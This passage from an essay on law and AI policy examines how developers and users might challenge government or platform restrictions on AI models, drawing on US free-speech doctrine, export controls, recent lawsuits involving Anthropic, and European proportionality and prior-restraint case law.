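The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a user can't rely on it to challenge Meta's use policy or Hugging Face's decision to delete a model. Under *NetChoice*, a host's choice of what to carry may be protected speech. A person whose model is removed could sue the host for breach of contract, but the host usually writes the contract.

Voluntary frameworks are also hard to challenge, because a company that cooperates receives no formal refusal that it could appeal. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June 2026 order on testing a de facto licensing system. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the secret framework that followed, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

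The export order against Anthropic that month had almost none of Freedman's safeguards. Lawfare explains that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and that the government disclosed no specific threat. An official said the government had first spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate.

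Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian engineers, sued over its loss of access on June 23, according to 凤凰网科技's *被切断AI模型访问，Anthropic客户起诉美国政府* (2026). The models became available again eight days later. Even a ruling for Legion would have concerned access to a closed model and left the legal status of published weights unresolved.

A similar letter about published weights might have no legal force, because export rules exempt software that is already widely available. A Harvard Law Review blog essay links this exception to First Amendment values.

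Courts can act against informal pressure when it becomes a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, although the commission had banned nothing. But such threats are hard to prove because a phone call may leave no record, and a company that wants the government's goodwill has little reason to sue.

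Anthropic sued after the Pentagon blacklisted it, and *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) describes a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its allies filed in support. A federal judge in California found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever officials restrict a model. A developer could then challenge a restriction in court even if weights aren't speech.

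### Proportionality in Europe

European Union law requires public measures to be proportionate. A restriction must help achieve a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. This principle protects business activity as well as speech, so a developer could challenge a licensing rule without first proving that weights are speech. But judges usually give legislators wide discretion when a danger is uncertain, and the principle sets no fixed deadlines like those in the American customs case.

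The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, allows prior restraints but examines them carefully. In 1991 it ruled on British orders that stopped newspapers printing material from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. It accepted the orders for the period before the book came out in the United States in July 1987, but not afterwards, when the contents were no longer secret. By the same reasoning, a European government would find it harder to justify blocking a model once people could download an equally capable one from China.
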